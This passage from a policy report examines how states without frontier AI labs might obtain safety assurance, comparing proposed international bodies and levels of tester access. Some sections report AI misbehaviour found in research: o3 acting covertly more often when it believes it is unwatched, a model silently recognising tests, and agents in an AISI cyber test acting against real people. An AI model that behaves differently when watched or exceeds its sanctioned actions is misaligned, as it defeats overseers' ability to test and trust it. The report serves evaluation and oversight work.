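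The summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors to give each country at least a basic amount of computing power.

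Regional pools of computing power would suit the work that local testers do. Kenya's staff could run their own fraud tasks on an open-weight model without waiting for Singapore, and several governments could share a machine that none of them would fully use alone. But expertise is often scarcer than computing power, as it was in the African evaluation projects, so a pool without a budget for training staff might be used mostly to run chatbots.

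A UN-supported network for AI capacity-building has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). At Bridgetown, Guterres called for comparable evaluations, common terminology and more national capacity to test whether systems work safely in local settings. If even half of the centres taught evaluation, they could train officials who now have to trust a lab's summary.

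The money is supposed to come from a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres said the target for a global AI fund was $3 billion. The fund is meant to support skills, data and computing power in general, so testing would have to compete with all of them for money. The fund is therefore unlikely to be split equally among the roughly 155 states with no national or EU institute, which would give each about $19 million, nearly three times what Brazil initially gave its institute.

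The fund is still a proposal, so poor countries would be unwise to budget for money from it. The organisers had expected pledges at Bridgetown, but Xinhua's reports on the summit mention no sum from any government or company.

According to allAfrica, Mottley agreed that a lab should have to pay when its agent attacks a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government shut off a lab's models in a crisis, and thought the right to stop using a model should be a condition of sale. These measures would not require a fund. Macron, speaking by video, wanted to make agreement with the Paris principles a condition of market access. Both leaders' conditions rely on a country's ability to refuse to buy, rather than on a UN framework.

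A kill switch also helps only if someone knows when to use it. The five banks could disconnect their fraud screen within minutes, but the supervisor would first have to learn that it was failing. Cutting off the banks' access would not stop criminals from using the same model from another country.

### China's organisation and America's objections

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. It would be open to all countries, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. By June 2026, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, was saying that Beijing was speeding up work to create it (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*).

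China mostly offers AI that members can use, much of it cheap or free. This also has some value for assurance, because several of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and a state with enough computing power can test them without asking permission. No American initiative offers developing countries as much access to strong models. But releasing a free model doesn't commit a lab to let anyone inspect how it trained the model, show testers the next one before release or warn users about incidents. A government that downloads the model may therefore still know very little about its safeguards.

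It is also unclear how independent the organisation would be of China, which hosts and sponsors it. It would have to be willing to publish unfavourable findings about Chinese models, and there is no evidence yet of whether it would. The same doubt would apply to a body based in Washington.

The UN has chosen to work with Beijing on AI. Guterres joined President Xi Jinping and other leaders at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July and urged governments and companies to make sure that AI benefits all countries, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). His appearance was not an endorsement of China's organisation, though it probably made the conference seem more international.

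The United States objects to the whole direction of this work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation, China took the opposite position at the same meeting. That month, President Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code on AI safety. The administration clearly prefers arrangements that it makes with its own companies.

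The United States does cooperate in some ways. It belongs to the Network, planned to send a diplomat to Bridgetown, and has made what the Center calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. That deal resembles the satellite warnings that the United States already shares with China. States without labs can easily be left out of such deals. For example, if an incident begins in California and spreads to a bank in Barbados, Barbados has no place in the deal.

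American officials have a reasonable argument for staying out of a global regulator. A body of 193 governments would include some that want the most dangerous capabilities for themselves, and a vote could give them influence over how labs secure their models. The argument is much weaker against a public repository of non-sensitive results, or a duty to warn a country when an AI agent has entered its health database, because neither would give anyone control of an American lab.

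### Could a state insist on a test?

An enforceable right needs someone who owes a duty and someone with the power to decide whether they have met it. The EU's AI Act provides both through its AI Office's powers. Cyprus benefits from it as an EU member, but Barbados and Sierra Leone have no equivalent, and none of the 2026 initiatives would give them one.

Labs that signed the Paris Declaration have accepted a duty but can decide for themselves when it applies. The September statement calls for mandatory testing but is not binding. The framework Guterres wants would not be a treaty. The Network's members share methods but keep their separate agreements with labs. A country that joined China's organisation would gain models to use, but not a right to inspect them.

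The Security Council is the only UN body that could, in principle, impose such a duty on every country. France argued there in September that AI spreads expertise people could use for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for international peace. But the United States and China, the two governments that control the labs, can each veto a resolution, so a binding right to test American or Chinese models would need the consent of both.

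Voluntary promises can still change what companies do. At the Seoul summit in 2024, a group of developers promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and METR has since found such policies at 12 companies. The summit doesn't explain all 12, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before it. A government that wants the Paris repository to exist can now hold the signatories to what they signed, and may embarrass some of them into paying for it.

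The table separates what each initiative offers a state without a frontier lab. None of the entries is legally binding on a lab.

| Initiative | Participation | Training | Results | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | For members, with some outreach to other countries | Shared methods and joint exercises | Published reports, sometimes without saying which model got which score | None through the Network itself |
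| UN panel and Global Dialogue | A voice for every country | Requests for a participation fund and joint sandboxes | Reviews of existing evidence | None |
| Call for Control | Open to any government that wants to sign | A request for capacity and expertise in all regions | A request for trusted evaluation and shared incident reports | A request for evaluators to have sufficient access |
| Paris Declaration | Signed by governments and companies | Shared tools and methods | A public repository of non-sensitive findings, with no deadline | For qualified evaluators, where appropriate |
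| Bridgetown summit | A proposed framework open to all | Proposed fund and regional computing pools, beside 27 existing UN-supported centres | A request for comparable evaluations and lessons from incidents | None |
| China's proposed organisation | Open to all countries | Cooperation on using AI | No specific promise | Cheap or free models to use, with no right to test before release |

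## What kinds of international body could provide assurance, and how would each work?

None of the diplomatic texts of 2026 would secure a test for the supervisor with five banks, but since at least 2023 researchers have been designing bodies that might. Most of these bodies are meant to restrain dangerous developers. The plans include countries without developers as future members or recipients of help, but it is often unclear how such a country would find out whether a particular model is safe.

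To compare the designs, suppose an American lab tells its government on 1 March that a new model is ready, and plans to release it on 31 March. The customer-service product that the five banks rent will switch to the new model on the release date. The supervisor wants to know whether the model makes it easier to break into a bank, and whether it will refuse to help a fraudster who writes in the national language. The dates below are illustrative, but they fit what testers managed in 2026.

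### Four institutions from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists jobs that might need an international body and groups them into four hypothetical institutions. Later proposals mostly build on this list. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI when they drew it up.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on risks and opportunities. The UN's panel of 40 experts now does roughly this. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor whether they comply. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build strong AI systems and distribute them to societies the market serves badly. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers large computers and models borrowed from the labs for research on making AI safer.

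States without labs would gain most from the Collaborative, which could negotiate prices and fund systems that work in neglected languages. But this would help them use AI rather than assure them that it is safe. Ho and colleagues also doubt that the Collaborative would do more good than other kinds of development aid, because poor education and infrastructure hold countries back more than lack of access.

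The Governance Organization matters more for assurance, and they see a conflict between breadth and speed in its design. A wide membership helps to build lasting agreement, but a small group of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first. They expect the Safety Project to begin with labs and governments like those of the United States and Britain, and to broaden later. The countries least able to test AI systems would therefore tend to join after others had chosen the tests.

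None of the four institutions is meant to answer a question like the supervisor's. The Commission would summarise research, but Ho and colleagues worried that there was too little research on advanced AI to summarise. The Governance Organization might confirm that American rules were adequate without looking at the new model. Five other designs come closer: a clearing house, a consortium of evaluators, an inspectorate, a certifier of governments and a fund for local testing.

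### A clearing house

A clearing house would collect the test results that national institutes already produce, put them into a common format and publish them. It would have no testers of its own. The Paris Declaration promises a repository that could grow into a clearing house.

In the example, the clearing house does nothing in March. American agencies examine the model, and Britain's institute perhaps gets a week with it. The lab releases the model on 31 March, and the institute publishes its findings on 7 April, as quickly as it did with Mythos. Two days later the clearing house posts an entry with the model's exact version, the languages tested and the number of attempts. The supervisor reads that the model can complete a long cyberattack and orders the banks to patch faster. The box for the national language is empty because nobody tested the model in it, so the supervisor knows where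 to spend any local testing money.

The clearing house could let anybody read the results, but it would have to be more careful about who submits them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts two approaches to membership. States join the Network because they share certain values, whereas China's proposed organisation requires only that they be sovereign. A clearing house could admit every sovereign state as a reader and require contributors to show how they tested. Members would vote mainly on the format and the choice of editor. If every government had to approve every line, as with some of the UN climate panel's documents, a lab might replace its model before the clearing house published the entry. A small office could do the work, so a few rich members could easily pay for it.

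The clearing house can also protect secrets easily, because each institute removes sensitive details before submitting a result. Its main weakness is that it can publish only what the institutes obtain and agree to share. If the White House again asked labs to keep models from British testers, the clearing house would have no British results for those models. An institute could also submit only its reassuring results, so contributors should have to list every test they start, including any they decide not to publish.

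Agreeing on a format would probably take longer than building the website. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of these governments regulate the same four functions in similar words but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether their testing rules cover the same product.

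Some researchers want governments to accept one another's test results as well as share them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that governments start by exchanging methods and testing together, and only gradually explore mutual recognition of results. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes mutual recognition of rules, with regular reviews. Mutual recognition would spare a lab from repeating the same cyber test in twenty countries, but it would not suit tests of local safeguards.

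### A consortium of evaluators

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a body that would organise tests but not run them. It would certify outside evaluators for particular risks, such as biological weapons, and assign them to each model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared that labs would choose undemanding evaluators if they could pick their own.

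Under this plan, the lab in the example applies to the consortium before training the model, probably the year before. The consortium decides that the model will be a frontier system, which needs repeated red-teaming for unexpected abilities, rather than a "fringe" system, which is no more advanced than models evaluators already understand. Three certified teams start work on 1 March, and by 25 March each has sent in a report that recommends approving or rejecting the model. By release day, the supervisor can read a public summary and learn from several teams, instead of one, whether the model helps people break into banks.

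The supervisor can get an answer to the question about fraud in the national language only if somebody pays a team to investigate it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the consortium set the prices of tests so that evaluators don't all choose the same subject. It could use the same power to pay more for a test in Telugu or Kiswahili.

The consortium's main members would be labs and evaluators. Members with a conflict of interest might have no vote, which would exclude the labs from most decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave the rest of the constitution open, but they like some features of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each country pays according to the size of its economy and has one vote. Large contributors have sometimes tried to get more influence there and have mostly failed. A consortium on that model could separate what a state pays from what it receives,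 which is probably necessary to distribute testing fairly.

They also don't settle how the consortium would be funded. Fees from labs would make the consortium dependent on the companies it examines, and governments could threaten to withdraw their money when they disliked a finding. Combining the two sources might at least prevent any one funder from closing it down.

The plan gives states without labs a say in governance but no stated right to order a test or receive a report. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want experts and officials from the Global South to help govern the consortium, and they warn that a body centred on the West could become unable to enforce anything. Under the plan, evaluators who find a dangerous new ability would quickly tell other evaluators and frontier developers, much as security researchers share unpatched flaws. The plan doesn't include bank supervisors in these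 alerts, but the consortium could also send them a short warning that leaves out the method.

The labs already share some information in this way without outsiders. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), six large companies cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, but very few details of how they share information are public. The paper also cites a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, so rival labs can evidently arrange access for one another when they want to.

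A consortium would get access from labs that agreed to join, or from governments that required a certified test before release. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that labs may hesitate, and suggest a small trial with at least one willing lab. They also fear that the consortium could become a lobby for its members, or a "zombie" that still exists but no longer does anything useful. A more immediate danger is another White House request like the one that interrupted Britain's early testing. That request would also have stopped a consortium that depended on American labs.

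### What pooling saves, and what it hides

A consortium could save states money by sharing tests. Suppose 100 states each want to test the same 10 models a year, and a test costs one unit. If every state runs its own tests, together they spend 100 × 10 × 1 = 1,000 units. If a consortium tests each model once, and every state adds a small local test of each model at 0.1 units, they spend 10 units on shared tests and 100 × 10 × 0.1 = 100 units on local ones. The total is 110 units, a saving of 89%.

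The actual saving would be smaller than 890 units, because most of the 100 states would never have paid for their own tests. The fourteen existing institutes are a better comparison. If each of them tested all 10 models, they would spend 140 units in total, and pooling could serve all 100 states for less than that.

Local testing makes up 100 of the 110 units, so a consortium that ran only the shared tests would leave about 91% of the cost with its members, including the poorest. The saving also depends heavily on local tests being cheap. If each cost 0.5 units, the total would rise to 510 and the saving would fall to 49%.

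The most serious problem with shared testing is that every state receives the same mistakes. Suppose each of the 10 models has a dangerous flaw, and a competent team misses such a flaw one time in ten. If 100 states test separately, about 10 of them miss the flaw in any one model, and the other 90 can warn them. With a single shared test, all 100 states usually learn about the flaw, but one time in ten none of them does. On average, 10 states miss each flaw either way. But over 10 models, the chance that the shared tests miss at least one flaw, leaving all 100 states unaware of it, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

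A second test of every model would cost only 10 more units, for a total of 120, and would reduce that chance to about 10%. This seems a very good use of the money. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also regard diversity and redundancy as the best protection while the science is so uncertain. But the 10% figure holds only if the two teams make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same AI grader, and it accepts harmful answers that begin with a warning, both will pass the same bad model. The second team should use different software and methods, and preferably work under a different government.

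### An inspectorate

An inspectorate would send its own staff into labs or data centres under a treaty. Belfield (2024) gives the fullest version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty). Belfield proposes four institutions: national regulation of frontier AI, an International AI Agency, an agreement to control the most advanced AI chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

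The agency would grow in five phases. Government institutes would first evaluate a generation of frontier models, then build up the Network, and then use international summits to agree on common safeguards. The agency would begin to monitor compliance only after that, mostly remotely. Trial inspections would come last. By the end of 2026, governments had completed the first phase and part of the second.

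If the whole plan existed, the lab in the example would have to give notice before training any model that needed more than about 10²⁶ calculations. The agency would check that the lab trained the model where it said it would and protected it as promised. Inspectors could start testing on 1 March without asking the lab's permission. They would report to the agency's board on 20 March, and the supervisor might have a summary several days before release. This would be the strongest evidence any of the five designs could produce.

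However, Belfield's inspectors would mainly look for unreported training and tampered chips. Early inspections might cover only a random selection of chips in a few very large data centres. Checking the chips would not show whether the model helps fraudsters. The treaty would also have to give inspectors the time, skills and legal right to test the model's behaviour before they could answer the supervisor's questions.

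The threat that backs up the agency is also poorly suited to this purpose. Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, participants would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This would put pressure on a country that wanted to build a large data centre with imported chips. But the companies that dominate chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the threat would be weakest against the United States, where most of the labs are. It would also have little effect on the supervisor's state, which buys too few chips for the restriction to matter.

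The agency Belfield proposes would have a "dual mandate" to spread the benefits of frontier AI as well as to keep it safe. For states without frontier labs, those benefits could include training and shared computing power. But the five-phase plan does not specify how members would vote, who would pay, or which members would see test results.

Membership would be a problem from the start. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Poor countries that rely on free Chinese models would then get no inspections of the models they use most. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson that would include China. The UN would convene the agency, and the United States and China would begin negotiating immediately to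 set up an initial version by 2028. The agency would cover both American and Chinese models, but those two countries would draft its initial terms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also warns, in its discussion of controls on AI hardware, that developing countries could end up with verification systems they can use but not govern.

Inspectors from many countries would learn a great deal about a lab, so other governments and companies would try to recruit or hack them. Belfield therefore proposes starting with remote checks that show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is computing. These checks protect the lab's secrets but, again, provide no information about the model's behaviour.

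Belfield also assumed that labs would produce a new generation of models every one or two years, which would keep the burden low. In 2026 Anthropic alone released new models in the spring, in June and twice in September, so inspectors would have to visit far more often than Belfield assumed.

The inspectorate fails if either host state refuses to sign the treaty, and it would take a long time to set up even if both signed. Belfield points out that the nuclear agency needed about thirteen years after its founding to get a standard inspection agreement.

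### A certifier of governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would inspect governments and leave the labs to their national regulators. It would certify a country if the country's rules met an international minimum and its regulators could enforce them. Member countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips.

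In the example, the certifier has nothing to do in March, because it approved the United States the year before. An American regulator reviews the model under the agreed rules, and the model goes on sale on 31 March. The supervisor can look up the American certificate immediately, but it shows only that the responsible government has acceptable rules. Both of the supervisor's questions remain unanswered, because a good regulator can still approve a bad model.

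The certificate contains so little because Trager and colleagues wanted to keep technical secrets from leaving a lab's home country. National regulators would examine the labs and act as a "firewall" between them and the international staff. The certifier might sometimes have to adopt a standard that a frontier state recommended without learning the technical reason for it. Trager and colleagues admit that frontier states will probably withhold some information even when sharing it would otherwise serve the public. Still, a lab would have much less reason to worry about leaks under this design than if foreign inspectors were in its building.

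They consider how the organisation could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries at the time, and give other seats to technical experts, civil society and states without labs. They also consider votes weighted by economic size, permanent seats and decisions by consensus. Any of these would favour powerful states, but those states might not join without an advantage like this. Their recommendations do not include a budget.

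Trager and colleagues claim that developing countries could take part cheaply, because the organisation could monitor companies for any government that lacked its own experts. But the service covers only companies under the legal authority of the state that requests it. It might help the supervisor by examining a local firm that had built the banks' fraud screen on top of the American model, but it could not examine the American lab.

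Some evidence suggests that certifying governments changes their laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls, works in a similar way. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. A country can pass the right laws and still have a lot of laundered money in its banks, and a country could similarly pass the right AI laws and still have unsafe AI.

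The design is most likely to fail when the certifier has to reject an important country. Trager and colleagues outline a standard under which governments would license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. A certifier that applied this standard honestly would have to fail the United States, because the US executive order of June 2026 creates no licences. The certifier's members would then have to stop importing American AI, and the five banks would lose the model they all rent. The certifier seems more likely to weaken the standard until the United States passes.

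To make members enforce the ban, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that write it into national law. Punishing offenders would then be the default, whereas international rules usually take special effort to enforce. But Trager and colleagues concede that if one key market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

### A fund for local testing

The last design would pay for staff, training and computing power in countries that have too little of them, and leave frontier testing to others. Membership could be open to donors and to every state without an institute.

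In March the fund has nothing to offer the supervisor. On 31 March, a testing team shared by several neighbouring countries buys access to the new model as an ordinary customer. It spends ten days testing the model on fraud cases that local bank staff helped write. On 10 April it reports that the model refuses to write a scam in English but will write it in the national language. The banks can restrict the product until the lab fixes the problem. The team cannot say much about what the model, with its safeguards removed, could do to a bank, because it has only the commercial version.

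Researchers usually treat this kind of help as a secondary job for a body with another purpose. Trager and colleagues would have their organisation lend experts to governments, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues would have the consortium advise regulators on building their own capacity. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the existing institutes won't fill the gap either. On average, they have a budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. Their mandate is to monitor frontier risks, such as biological and cyber threats, which on this view excludes most of the harm that AI already does in the Global South.

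That budget gives a rough idea of what a fund would cost. Giving $10 million a year to each of the roughly 155 states with no national or EU institute would cost $1.55 billion a year, and the $3 billion that the UN hopes to raise for AI capacity of all kinds would last less than two years. Giving the same amount to a testing team at each of the 27 regional centres in the UN-supported network would cost $270 million a year, and $3 billion would last about eleven years. Regional teams are the more sensible plan, although each would have to serve several governments and many languages.

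The form of the fund's support matters almost as much as the amount. Adan and colleagues distinguish the power to design an evaluation from control over the money, computers and model access it needs. In the twelve African projects they examined, evaluators who had only the first were never more than partly independent. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluators' control while it lasts, because the donor can't withdraw it at will, but they count free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluators' control. A fund should therefore commit cash for several years at a time and be wary of computing credits donated by the labs whose models the teams will test.

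Votes on the board could follow the same principle. If donors had a majority, they might pay mainly for tests of risks that threaten them. If recipients held at least half the votes, local teams would have more freedom, but donors might give less.

A fund holds few dangerous secrets, because its teams mostly work with products on sale or with open-weight models. It also needs less from host states than the other designs do, but they can still cut off its teams' access to a model. The American export order in June would have cut off a local team testing Fable 5, along with everyone else. The more ordinary risk is that a grant ends after three years and the best testers take better-paid jobs abroad.

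### The five compared

The speeds in the table come from the example and assume that each body already exists and gets the cooperation it needs.

| Design | Evidence obtained | Speed | Fairness | Dependence on host states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house | Whatever national institutes find and agree to publish | Nine days after release | Everyone can read the same results, but the institutes choose what to test | High, because the institutes need permission for early access |
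| Consortium | Tests of the unreleased model by several teams | By release day | Good only if states without labs can vote and order tests | High, because a host can tell its labs not to take part |
| Inspectorate | Potentially the strongest, if the treaty covers a model's behaviour | Several days before release | Depends on who may join and who sees the reports | Complete until the host signs, then lower |
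| Certifier | A judgment on a government's rules, with no finding about the model | Immediate | Small states get a voice but would suffer most from a trade ban | High, because the host's own regulator examines the labs |
| Fund | Local tests of products on sale and open-weight models | Ten days after release | Best for states with the least capacity | Low for open-weight models, moderate for commercial products |

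No single type of body in the table could reliably answer both of the supervisor's questions. A consortium could find out whether the model helps people break into banks, a fund could pay for the test in the national language, and a clearing house could publish both results together. Governments could start all three without a treaty, using existing institutes and regional centres. In the pooling example, the combination would cost about 120 units with a second shared test, and nearly all of that would go to local work.

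These three bodies would still be unable, on their own, to overcome a host state's refusal to grant early access. An inspectorate could do so only if that state had already agreed to be bound, and a certifier could punish the refusal only if its members were willing to do without American or Chinese models. A clearing house could at least keep a public record of each refusal, at almost no cost, listing the institute that asked, the date and the reason it was given.

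## How could testers from many countries get enough access without leaking the model?

Suppose a host state and its labs agree to let testers from a dozen countries examine a new model before release. Some of those countries spy on one another, and a few would like to build a rival model. The lab will want to know what each tester could copy, while the testers will want enough access to find problems the lab missed. Many tests can meet both needs, but testing the most dangerous abilities thoroughly requires much of what someone would need to steal the model.

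### What testers need

Testers need access to the model, information about it, time, and the freedom to report what they find. Without that freedom, nobody outside the lab will learn anything from their work.

Information about the model helps testers interpret its answers. If a model does not explain how to make a toxin, it may lack the knowledge, or the lab may have instructed it to refuse. Testers who can read its instructions can tell which. They can also ask the lab about its own results. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This was useful, but the assurance came from the company being examined.

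Time matters because a model can behave differently on each attempt. If it does something dangerous in 8% of attempts, a tester with time for only ten has a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). After fifty attempts, the chance is below 2%. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of serious risks, but testers have often had about a week. With three weeks or less, they usually have to reuse old tests and can't repeat the ones that fail. But if testing takes longer, the lab may keep changing the model in the meantime, and the testers may end up examining a version that is never released.

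Charnock and colleagues combine these needs into three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What testers get | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers and written reasoning, versions without refusals or filters, basic information, and at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses. Finding none gives only basic assurance |
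| AL2 (grey-box) | Also the chance to retrain the model on their own data, the probabilities behind its choice of words, and details of the lab's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how its safeguards hold up under serious attack |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also the model's internal signals, the safety filters themselves, the lab's full test reports, and more than 20 business days | The most accurate judgment available, including whether the model hides abilities that its answers don't reveal |

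They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for big jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. Even AL1 requires more time than many testers have had.

Charnock and colleagues think labs could offer AL2 now. OpenAI and Anthropic have already let the British and American institutes examine several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters work. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

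### Models that notice the test

Most outside testers still just ask a model questions and read its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare this to doing biology without a microscope. The method has become less reliable because models increasingly detect that they are being tested.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, gives the best evidence that deeper access matters. Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it took covert action less often when the reasoning included remarks about being in a test. Removing such remarks raised the rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester with ordinary black-box access could not have discovered this, because the experiment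 requires editing the model's reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the model can notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal signals of Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have missed most of it. When Anthropic suppressed the signals linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

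Apollo therefore wants outside testers to get the model's raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards and the right to retrain the model. Where testers can reasonably suspect that the model recognizes tests, Apollo wants them to get the model's internal signals by default. If a lab can make its model treat a test as real use, Apollo thinks outsiders should get an equivalent method. Its general rule is parity, meaning that outside testers should have whatever access the lab's own testers relied on, unless the lab can show that they don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this rule, but Anthropic's experiments on its own models support the argument.

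A model's ability to detect testing weakens reassuring black-box results much more than alarming ones. A black-box test of fraud in the national language is still useful to the supervisor with five banks, because the criminals also have only black-box access. The testers should base their questions on real bank conversations, so that the model is less likely to detect the test. But Apollo is probably right that outsiders will soon need more than black-box access to confirm a lab's claims about the risk that a model deceives its own developers.

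### What could go wrong

Labs have reasons to worry about deeper access. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model ended up on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025 attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to copy large amounts of customer data.

Both cases come from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the report of a RUSI taskforce. Google supported the project, which drew on three online workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts from labs, evaluation firms, government and cybersecurity. The taskforce identified seven risks, any of which could lead to someone using the model to do harm: theft of the model, theft of enough know-how to rebuild it, tampering, evasion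 of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the job is over.

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk, using low, medium or high. They match each risk with precautions and say whether the lab or both sides should take them. For example, they rate access to read a model's internals as high for theft and accidental exposure. The lab would provide a secure computing environment that blocks exports, and both sides would screen staff and review the logs. They rate access to alter the model, perhaps by retraining it, as high for tampering, evasion of safeguards, harmful use and lingering access. The lab should also make the tester's credentials expire automatically in that case.

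Asking the model questions and seeing test results are among the least risky forms of access, but neither is harmless. Questions can reveal ways around the safeguards, and a list of known weaknesses would help an attacker. Hurel and colleagues want testers to tell the lab about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours.

The ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The framework also covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, which is a bigger limitation for an international body. States appear in it mostly as attackers, yet some of those states would be members of the body, and one of the testers might work for an intelligence service.

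Testers can also cause harm by accident, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found on 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it restricted internet access and began monitoring tests in real time, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

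Few institutes are as well staffed as AISI, and most have no similar cyber agency to call. A lab could reasonably ask how a new institute with six employees would have handled the same situation.

### People and rooms

An international body could limit these risks by using a small shared team. Member states would lend it staff for a few years, the body would vet them, and they would test models on behalf of all members. The main advantage is that fewer people would have access. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking something or losing a password to a hacker. If all 193 UN members gave access to three people each, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 44%. With a shared team of 20, it would be about 2%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but a small team would be much less likely to have a leak with any plausible number.

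Tlaie and Farrell consider the lab's own premises the most secure place for the team to test, because the model never leaves and the lab controls who has access to it. Other industries already use escorts, document rooms and bans on wireless devices for similar visits. But governments may see foreign testers in a sensitive facility as spies or as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Tlaie and Farrell think such visits will have to be voluntary for now, because there is no global authority to settle the terms.

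It makes more sense for testers to work at terminals in a neutral city such as Geneva, with the model left on the lab's computers, than to move the model there. A neutral site seems fairer, and the lab would find it harder to watch the testers work. Moving the model too would require export approval from the lab's home state and create another copy to guard.

A standing team of testers from many countries, working in a purpose-built facility, is still a proposal, but parts of it have precedents. American and British testers examined OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024, and in early 2026 METR worked inside Anthropic on an exercise to attack the company's defences.

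A distant state would have to trust that the team was competent, that the lab had shown it the real model, and that nobody had pressured the team to keep quiet. A citizen on the team would help with the last of these, even if that person couldn't share any secrets. If a Kenyan tester signs a report, Kenya's government at least knows that someone on the team would have objected to hiding problems.

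### Questions from a distance

Testers usually work remotely. They send questions to the model over a secure connection, and its trained parameters stay with the lab. In February and March 2026, METR had this kind of access to four companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. A lab can also let testers run some deeper analyses over the same connection without giving them the parameters.

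Remote black-box testing is well established, some grey-box testing has happened, and white-box testing by outsiders is mostly an idea. Remote connections are also a target for attackers. Tlaie and Farrell list phishing, carelessly stored passwords, disgruntled contractors and state espionage among the threats, and recommend recording every action in logs that nobody can alter.

A state testing remotely has to trust that the model it tests is the one customers will get. Testers can partly check this by asking the commercial product the same harmless questions after release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests similarly comparing answers over time to detect whether a developer has changed the model it is running. The state also has to trust the lab not to train its next model on the test questions, even by accident.

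### Tests that the lab can't read

The lab could instead run tests that outside states write, while an observer watches. No foreign tester would need access to the model. However, the lab would see the questions, and the observer couldn't tell whether the lab had prepared the model for them.

In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reported the first live trial of a way round this. Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, without giving them the model. The setup was also meant to prevent Google from reading their questions.

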